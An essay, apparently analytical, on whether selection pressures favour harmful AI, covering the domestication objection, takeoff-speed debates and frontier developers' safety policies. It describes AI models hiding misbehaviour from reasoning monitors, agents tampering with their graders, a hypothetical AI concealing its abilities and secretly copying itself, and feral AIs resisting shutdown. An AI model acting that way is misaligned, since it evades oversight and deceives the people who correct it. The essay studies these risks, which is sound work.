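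Lo and Zhao also point out that judging AIs takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of doing it well. People who leave the judging to others do better, so the accuracy the arrangement depends on may decline. A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), models how selection and learning shape an AI's choice between performing a task well and obeying rules of conduct.

These models largely meet Cowen's request, although the AIs in them do not negotiate contracts. They show that selection can favour helpful or harmful AIs, depending on how accurately people judge and how much they are willing to pay. The results therefore support neither Hendrycks's confidence nor Cowen's optimism.

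### The domestication objection

Philosophers had meanwhile produced a more detailed reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, by Maarten Boudry, who has written on biological and cultural evolution, and Simon Friederich, who has written on AI safety. *Philosophical Studies* published it in September 2024 as part of a special issue on AI safety. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, the issue's editor called the evolutionary argument "influential" but judged that the paper showed serious problems with it.

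Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet the Lewontin conditions, but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how smoothly success varies with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical biological populations cluster in one region. Marginal cases lie further out, such as computer viruses that spread without mutating, or empires that grow without having anything like offspring.

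Boudry and Friederich put AI development far from the typical cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers replace whole designs instead of making small random changes. These differences make AI evolution harder to predict, but they aren't necessarily reassuring, since bacteria also swap genes, which helps antibiotic resistance spread.

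Boudry and Friederich's argument depends most on the difference between blind selection and breeding. Lewontin's conditions are met whether natural forces or breeders determine which variants reproduce. Dogs have evolved under these conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from having puppies. So, according to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AIs undergo selection. Then he uses the narrow meaning, blind selection, to conclude that they will become selfish.

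In biology, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems thoroughly domesticated by that test, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Harris accepts only part of this argument. People can still choose which designs to run, but they have less say over which designs are available as AIs take over more of the work of designing their successors.

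An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection can't explain how the selfishness arose. For a properly Darwinian explanation, deception would need to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

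The charge of circularity works against arguments that an AI will scheme to protect itself, but not against arguments that selection favors traits that mislead people without any scheming. A flattering assistant spreads because users like it, whether or not it cares about its own survival. In Harris's model, deception spreads in the same way.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could breed dangerous AIs by accident. Air travel and nuclear power both became much safer despite commercial competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe companies. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses and that engineers understand it less well. But they point out that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing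 about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out poisonous, but the breeders' poor understanding did not make the selection blind.

The comparison with aviation works best for harms that customers notice and dislike, such as plane crashes. It works less well for flattery, which many people enjoy, and for bad advice given in a pleasant tone, which a user may never find out was bad.

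Both sides accept that AIs could "go feral", as a domesticated animal does when it escapes and starts choosing its own mates, if they copied themselves without human supervision. If superintelligent AIs then competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The two do not think every escape would have this result, since highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

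Boudry (2025) reports in *The Selfish Machine* that writing their joint paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously and made Friederich worry less about them, though Friederich still worries about other routes to disaster. Boudry still doubts that market competition will produce selfish AIs, but he called Hendrycks's paper "seminal" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to a 2026 paper by evolutionary biologists. In Quillette, he argues that natural selection is a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

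### How much correction is enough

The earlier example of flattering assistants, which start as half the population and spread 1.2 times as fast as plain ones, can help quantify the dispute. Suppose that each round, developers find a fraction $u$ of the flatterers' copies and retrain them to be plain.

If flatterers make up a share $x$ of the population, they leave $1.2x$ copies for every $1-x$ copies of plain assistants, or $1+0.2x$ in total. Only a fraction $1-u$ of the flatterers' copies still flatter after retraining. The share in the next round is therefore

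$$x' = \frac{1.2(1-u)x}{1+0.2x}.$$

Unless nobody flatters, this share stops changing when $1+0.2x = 1.2(1-u)$, which gives $x = 1-6u$. If developers correct 10% of the flattering copies each round ($u = 0.1$), the share settles at 40%. If half of assistants flatter at first, it falls to about 44% after ten rounds, whereas without correction it rises to 86%. If only 1% flatter at first, the share rises towards 40%, so this much correction limits flattery but doesn't stop it from spreading.

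The formula gives zero when developers correct one copy in six, or about 17%, so flattery dies out at that rate and above. If they correct 20% of the copies, the share of flattering copies falls from a half to about 18% after ten rounds and 2% after fifty. Biologists call this a balance between selection and mutation, with retraining here corresponding to mutation.

These figures support Boudry and Friederich on an important point, that breeders don't need to catch most flattering copies. If those copies have a 20% advantage, catching one in five each round is enough to offset it.

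But the required correction rate depends on how much faster flatterers spread. If people copy flatterers $w$ times as often as plain assistants, developers must correct more than $1-1/w$ of the flatterers' copies to eliminate flattery. They must correct more than a third if flatterers spread 1.5 times as fast, and more than half if they spread twice as fast. Correcting 20% would eliminate flattery in the original example, but if flatterers spread 1.5 times as fast, 40% of assistants would still flatter. Whether domestication works therefore depends on how much faster flatterers spread and how often developers correct them, and neither Hendrycks nor his critics measured these rates.

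### When competition weakens the breeder

Hendrycks had anticipated much of the domestication objection in his appendix. He wrote that people may nominally choose which AIs to keep, but competition constrains their choices. A company that selects whatever helps it keep up with its rivals is performing artificial selection in name only. In the flattery example, competition can make flattery more advantageous and also discourage developers from spending money to correct it.

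One careful developer doesn't protect the whole population either. Imagine two developers with 100 assistants each, half of them flatterers. The careful developer corrects 20% of flattering copies each round, and the other corrects none. After ten rounds, the careful developer has reduced flattery among its assistants to about 18%, but it has only about 184 assistants, while its rival has about 360. Flattery in the combined population has risen from 50% to 63%. This illustrates Hendrycks's point that even if some developers make safe AIs, less scrupulous developers can still outcompete them. Requiring both developers to correct 20% of flattering copies would solve the problem in this example, which is why he called for regulation and international cooperation.

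Correction can also favour traits that are harder to detect. Suppose some assistants keep the same 1.2-fold advantage but flatter so subtly that developers catch only 5% of them. If developers catch 20% of the obvious flatterers, those will disappear, and subtle flattery will settle at 70%. Something like this has happened in training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning led the models to hide it rather than stop. The paper also describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Both cases concern training and testing rather than competition between products, but they weaken the assumption that breeders get the trait they select for. In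 Lo and Zhao's own model, too, very strong penalties can make evasion more advantageous than real compliance.

Sometimes the breeder wants the harmful trait. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", citing a military that selects AIs for lethality. Boudry argues that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers. That may be true, but it protects the makers, not their targets. Many of the selfish behaviours on Hendrycks's list are also traits that a breeder could want. Employers may want AIs that replace workers, and companies may want products that customers find hard to give up. An AI can have these traits and still be perfectly obedient, so keeping AIs domesticated would not prevent the harm.

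## The dispute over how fast AI will take off

Hendrycks assumed that AIs would have time to spread and diversify before any one of them took control. The singleton story assumed the opposite, so anyone who came to doubt a fast takeoff had one less reason to ignore selection. This doubt may have helped cause the revival, and it came early enough to do so. By August 2020, 69% of surveyed researchers had lowered their probability for the single-superintelligence scenario, though not necessarily because they expected a slower takeoff.

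Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky, who expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano took up Hanson's side in 2018 with a post called "Takeoff Speeds". He was a moderate gradualist who gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

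### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano therefore expected several years of very fast growth, with plenty of warning, before growth became even faster.

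Yudkowsky and Christiano argued online in September 2021 about how fast AI would take off. Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", with little sign in the economy of what was coming.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as much effect on the world. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved along fairly smooth curves. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was nearly there but had no practical use. He could think of no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

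He also thought weaker AIs might have little visible effect for reasons unrelated to their ability. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads until the world ended. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act.

Much of the exchange concerned the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar, yet chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple improvements in those abilities went unused for millions of years. He argued that AI companies want useful products and so would not leave such improvements unused. Yudkowsky answered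 that this explains why AI might develop more smoothly but doesn't show that it will.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about AIs that improve AI. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it, and to speed up research gradually. Yudkowsky sketched a case in which AI passes through the mediocre stage inside one laboratory. The developers get excited by an AI that is good at rebuilding itself and give it ten times the computing power. The resulting system works out that it should hide its abilities, and secretly runs a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet.

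In 2021, AI contributed very little to AI research, so neither side had any measurements of its contribution. They were choosing between historical analogies, but the choice mattered for selection. Astral Codex Ten explained that in a slow takeoff, political and economic competition among many parties would mostly determine the outcome, while in a fast one, whoever had the first AI to take off would be in complete control.

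### Turning assumptions into a duration

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to replace the analogies with a calculation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

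His framework measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. A developer that makes its algorithm twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without using more chips. He first estimates how much more effective compute the 100% AI needs than the 20% AI, and then how quickly developers will cover that gap as they spend more and AI does a growing share of the research.

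Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap at that pace takes four years. If AI assistance doubles the pace from the halfway point, the first factor of 100 takes two years and the second takes one, so the takeoff lasts three years. Under the same assumptions, a gap of 100 takes a year and a half, and a gap of a million takes four and a half years. Nobody has observed the size of the gap, so the answer depends heavily on a guess. The research group Epoch AI programmed the full model and lets readers enter their own guesses in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

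Davidson estimated that takeoff would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI arriving within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. This is a slow takeoff by the usual definition, but the review compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous but steep descent.

The model can't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, though, because it assumes Christiano's main premise. Davidson explained in a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that capabilities in the framework rise continuously with more computing and more work on algorithms. The framework can't produce a sudden jump from a new kind of design. The model did show that someone could accept Christiano's smooth curves and still expect the whole transition to take four years or less.

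### Speed and the number of developers

People on both sides tended to conflate when powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether one developer or one AI will get far ahead of the others. These are separate questions. Powerful AI could arrive in 2027 and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2060 and improve overnight. Selection needs a population to act on, and that population disappears only if one developer or AI gets far ahead.

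A slow takeoff can still end without a population of competing AI systems. If one government took over every AI laboratory in the world and ran a single system for twenty years, that system would have no competitors, however gradually it improved.

Selection can have a large effect even in a fast takeoff, because it depends on the number of rounds of copying, and a fast takeoff may fit more of them into a month. Suppose three developers reach human-level AI in the same month, and all three get far beyond it within six months. Each releases a new version every month. As in the earlier example, half of all assistants flatter their users at first, and each release multiplies the ratio of flatterers to plain assistants by 1.2. After six releases, flatterers outnumber plain assistants by about three to one. If AI does most of the development work and new versions come out every week, the same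 six months contain 26 releases, and about 99% of assistants end up flattering their users.

It may also leave people less able to correct the results. Suppose developers' staff find and retrain 20% of flattering copies at each monthly release, enough to eliminate flattery eventually. If releases come four times as often and the staff spread the same effort over them, they catch about 5% each time, and the share of assistants that flatter settles at 70%. Developers could automate the checking, but then they would have to trust the automated checkers, which was one of Christiano's worries in 2019.

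Takeoff speed indirectly affects the number of competitors, because a short lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. A developer three months ahead of its rival is about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable and could perhaps stop the rival from ever catching up. This is the sound part of the argument that a fast takeoff leads to a singleton, though it still depends on how long the lead is and whether the rival can copy or steal what the leader has.

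### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people in this dispute had measurements to argue about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

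The pace then seemed to pick up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January with a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Time horizons grew a little over threefold a year at the original seven-month doubling time, and they grow about sevenfold a year at the rate since 2023. A three-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.35 in time horizon at the original rate, about 1.6 at the rate since 2023 and about 2 at the rate since 2024, all far below 8,000.

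The rate at which time horizons are growing is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a large systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

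Some of the early growth in AI time horizons was also easier to achieve than it looked. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated time horizons of less than 4 minutes for the first versions of GPT-4 and an hour for a leading model of early 2025, so the progress between them included this easier range. The best models are now far beyond that range, so it can't explain the pace of progress in 2026.

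A more serious doubt is that the tasks may not represent real work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

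These gaps fit the view in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt even a very capable technology. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. If he and Narayanan are right about a slow takeoff, there will be many competing AIs, as the selection argument requires, but people will also have years to notice harmful traits and select against them, which weakens the argument.

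### The research feedback loop

The evidence that moved forecasters most was about AI research itself. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to examine whether AI was speeding up work there. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models.

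Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Effective compute grows partly because developers buy more computing, and AI assistance did not speed up that part. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's own figure is roughly two to three times.

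Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

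It is less clear whether the loop will now accelerate itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that readers were drawing from the assessment. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The loop requires better models to supply more research labour, more labour to produce more research even if computing for experiments is scarce, and more research to produce better models. Davidson thought the assessment showed that the first step was much stronger than he had believed. It also ruled out the strictest view of the computing bottleneck, since a twofold speed-up had already happened, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three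 times faster.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI-driven research in 2025, changed its forecasts more sharply. Its timelines had barely moved in August 2026, but in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now inferred.

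These results partly support both sides of the 2021 debate. AI became moderately good at speeding up AI research before it became superhuman at it, as Christiano expected. But in late 2026 the world economy was growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If the forecasts for 2027 are right and superintelligence soon follows, it may arrive before the economy can complete a four-year doubling, which would make Yudkowsky right about the economy.

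### The case for rapid superintelligence

Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still expects superintelligence to follow quickly after human-level AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that there is no reason for progress to pause at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Human brains could not grow much larger without making birth harder, whereas adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips. An AI that can redesign AI systems can also use each improvement to make the next.

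Go is a favourable example because it has clear rules and an automatic score. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that AI won't pass people at everything so abruptly. These results don't refute MIRI, because MIRI expects weaker AIs to have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. The speed-up at Anthropic also fits the feedback loop MIRI describes, which was speculative when Yudkowsky debated Christiano.

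None of these arguments implies that only one developer will build superintelligence. The points about chips, algorithms and the lack of a ceiling at human level apply to every developer, and MIRI itself warns about research labs in the plural. The main challenge to selection arguments is timing. If the first superintelligence kills everyone soon after it is trained, selection has no time to do harm, even if two rivals were only a month behind. Selection arguments require several AIs and a world that survives long enough for their differences to matter.

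### Whether interest in selection fell

Interest in selection shows little sign of having fallen as progress sped up, though it should have if doubt about fast takeoff sustained the revival. METR reported the faster trend in January 2026. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. That year, Harris published his mathematical theory of self-designing AIs, evolutionary biologists published the paper that Boudry answered, and other researchers ran the simulated-market experiment. Lo and Zhao released their model of coevolution in November, the month forecasts jumped.

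This is weak evidence. A handful of papers can't show whether the total number rose, and researchers may have begun them a year or more before publication. Faster progress also draws attention to every kind of AI risk, so the number of papers on selection could rise even as their share of the field shrank. The largest change in forecasts happened only a few weeks ago, too recently to have affected published work on selection.

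Doubt about fast takeoff better explains how the revival began. Christiano's post came out in 2018, a year before his essay on failure and three years before Critch's production web. It gave readers a reason to take scenarios with many actors seriously, based on the history of technology rather than on observations of which AIs were spreading.

It works less well for later years because selection arguments mainly need several developers to stay in the race, and acceleration didn't undermine that expectation. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect an automated researcher within about a year, think China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Acceleration did give readers who had tied selection to a slow takeoff, as Hendrycks partly did, cause to reconsider in 2026.

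## Competition among the leading AI developers

Selection arguments require several developers to be near the frontier, the level of the most capable AI at a given time, and several have stayed there since 2023. The evidence that competition makes them less cautious is mixed, because they have dropped safety commitments but have also occasionally stopped work for safety reasons.

### The leader's advantage since GPT-4

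OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for most of a year no rival clearly matched it. In December, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but the public could not use it until February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and by the end of the month it had taken first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the following year. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

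Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close his rivals were. Leaderboards also suggest that the competition is close, although a ranking doesn't show how far apart two developers are.

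OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its lead in early 2023 was larger than the release dates suggested. Hendrycks published his paper the month GPT-4 came out, when OpenAI was unusually far ahead. The gap narrowed a year later, which supports his forecast of many competing AIs, but this happened too late to explain why he made the argument.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

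Anthropic is a good test of whether competition weakens caution because it had promised to pause training under certain conditions. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

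Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, was more specific. It required stricter protection against theft for models that reached a certain level of capability. If a model reached that level during training before the protection was in place, Anthropic promised to "pause training until" it was. If stopgap measures could not make an existing model safe enough, the company would withdraw it from use or delete its trained parameters, though it considered this unlikely.

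These promises did not depend on what rivals did, but a footnote elsewhere in the policy allowed an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

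The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic put the more demanding safeguards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor has contained the risk. It will then delay until it has contained the risk at least as well as they have.

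If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the first situation will seldom arise. The second requires good information about every serious rival, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The new policy contains no promise to delay in a close race between companies that can't inspect one another's safeguards.

Anthropic called its reason a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument closely resembles Hendrycks's claim that less scrupulous developers outcompete careful ones.

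But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had met the stricter 2025 standard at reasonable cost. It gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some protections that later models might need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for any company to build alone.

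Competition explains only part of Anthropic's decision to give up the promise, since a monopolist would face the same ambiguous tests and the same hackers. The part it does explain rests on Anthropic's prediction that a developer that paused would lose ground and give way to a less careful rival, which had not happened to any developer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had a similar provision, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's old footnote also depended on something a rival had done, but its 2026 policy drops the unilateral promise before any rival has misbehaved.

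### Who critics blamed

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organised a public protest against Anthropic in November 2026, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signers include Hendrycks, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting AI to develop faster. The statement does not mention the pause commitment by name, but *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision.

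"Weakened" is a fair description of that decision, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic published the new policy in full with a long explanation and the press covered it.

The signers blame Anthropic's ambition, which they call a "reckless attempt to amass power". Earlier in the year, the same organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had blamed competition. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Better leaders would help if Anthropic's leaders are the problem, but if the problem is competition, any company in Anthropic's position would probably do much the same, as in Critch's stories, which end the same way even when the roles change. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described outsiders who thought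 Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

### When caution or the state prevailed

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

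OpenAI still had the second-ranked model in November, so it kept its place near the frontier despite two short pauses. However, the effects of a delay in training may appear only in later models.

Anthropic then delayed its own work, although no promise clearly required it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

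Six weeks is a substantial loss if rivals are close behind, since it is nearly half of a three-month lead. At the two doubling times METR reported in January 2026, the best models' time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.25 to 1.4 in six weeks. But outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

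The US government intervened more forcefully on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the result a de facto licensing system.

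The state removed the models even though customers wanted them, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that people still control which AIs reproduce. But a government that chooses among AIs spreads whatever its officials favour, which may not be safety, and it has much less power over developers in other countries.

All of these interruptions lasted weeks. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The interruptions show that competition leaves some room for caution, but not that a developer would accept losing its place at the frontier.

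### Why a race is different from selection

People inside the industry describe a race. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress.

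Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain such a race without any selection. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if they work at the same speed, but if only one hurries, that developer gets 70. Each developer that hurries also raises the risk of a disaster, and this added risk lowers the average payoff of both developers by 15 each.

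If both developers are careful, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it gets 70 − 15 = 55 and the careful one gets 30 − 15 = 15. If both hurry, each gets 50 − 30 = 20. A developer does better by hurrying whether its rival is careful (55 rather than 50) or hurries too (20 rather than 15), so both hurry and each ends up with 20 instead of 50.

The two developers in this example can be identical, so there is no variation. Nothing is copied, and neither developer goes out of business. Each predicts what will happen and acts first, much as Anthropic did in February.

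Because developers can plan, they can also escape the trap. If the game is repeated and each promises to be careful as long as the other is, a developer that breaks the agreement gains 5 once and then loses 30 in every later round. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures follows similar logic. Both arrangements work only if each side can see what the other is doing.

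Natural selection can't make agreements of this kind. It also needs a reasonably large population to work reliably, because luck decides much of what happens in a small one. A standard model of this, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, has a population of fixed size $N$. At each step, a copy of one member replaces another member chosen at random, until all are alike. If half the members have a trait at first, and that trait makes a member $w$ times as likely to be the one copied, the probability that everyone ends up with it is

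$$\frac{1}{1+w^{-N/2}}.$$

Suppose three of six developers are hasty and three are careful, and hastiness makes a developer 1.2 times as likely to be copied. The probability that all six end up hasty is only about 63%, compared with 50% if hastiness gave no advantage. With 20 developers split evenly, the probability is 86%, and with 100 it is about 99.99%. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, but they release many models and test many versions of each feature, so selection can act far more reliably on models and features than on developers.

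Developers' policies on military work show how a whole industry can change without selection among companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed course and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work.

None of the six companies had dropped out. If each counts as leaving one successor, their fitness is equal and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. The entire rise, from a third to 100%, then comes from the second term, which measures change within each company. The companies changed their own rules, and competition may well have been one of the reasons. Weighting companies by revenue could give a different answer if defence contracts helped some of them grow faster.

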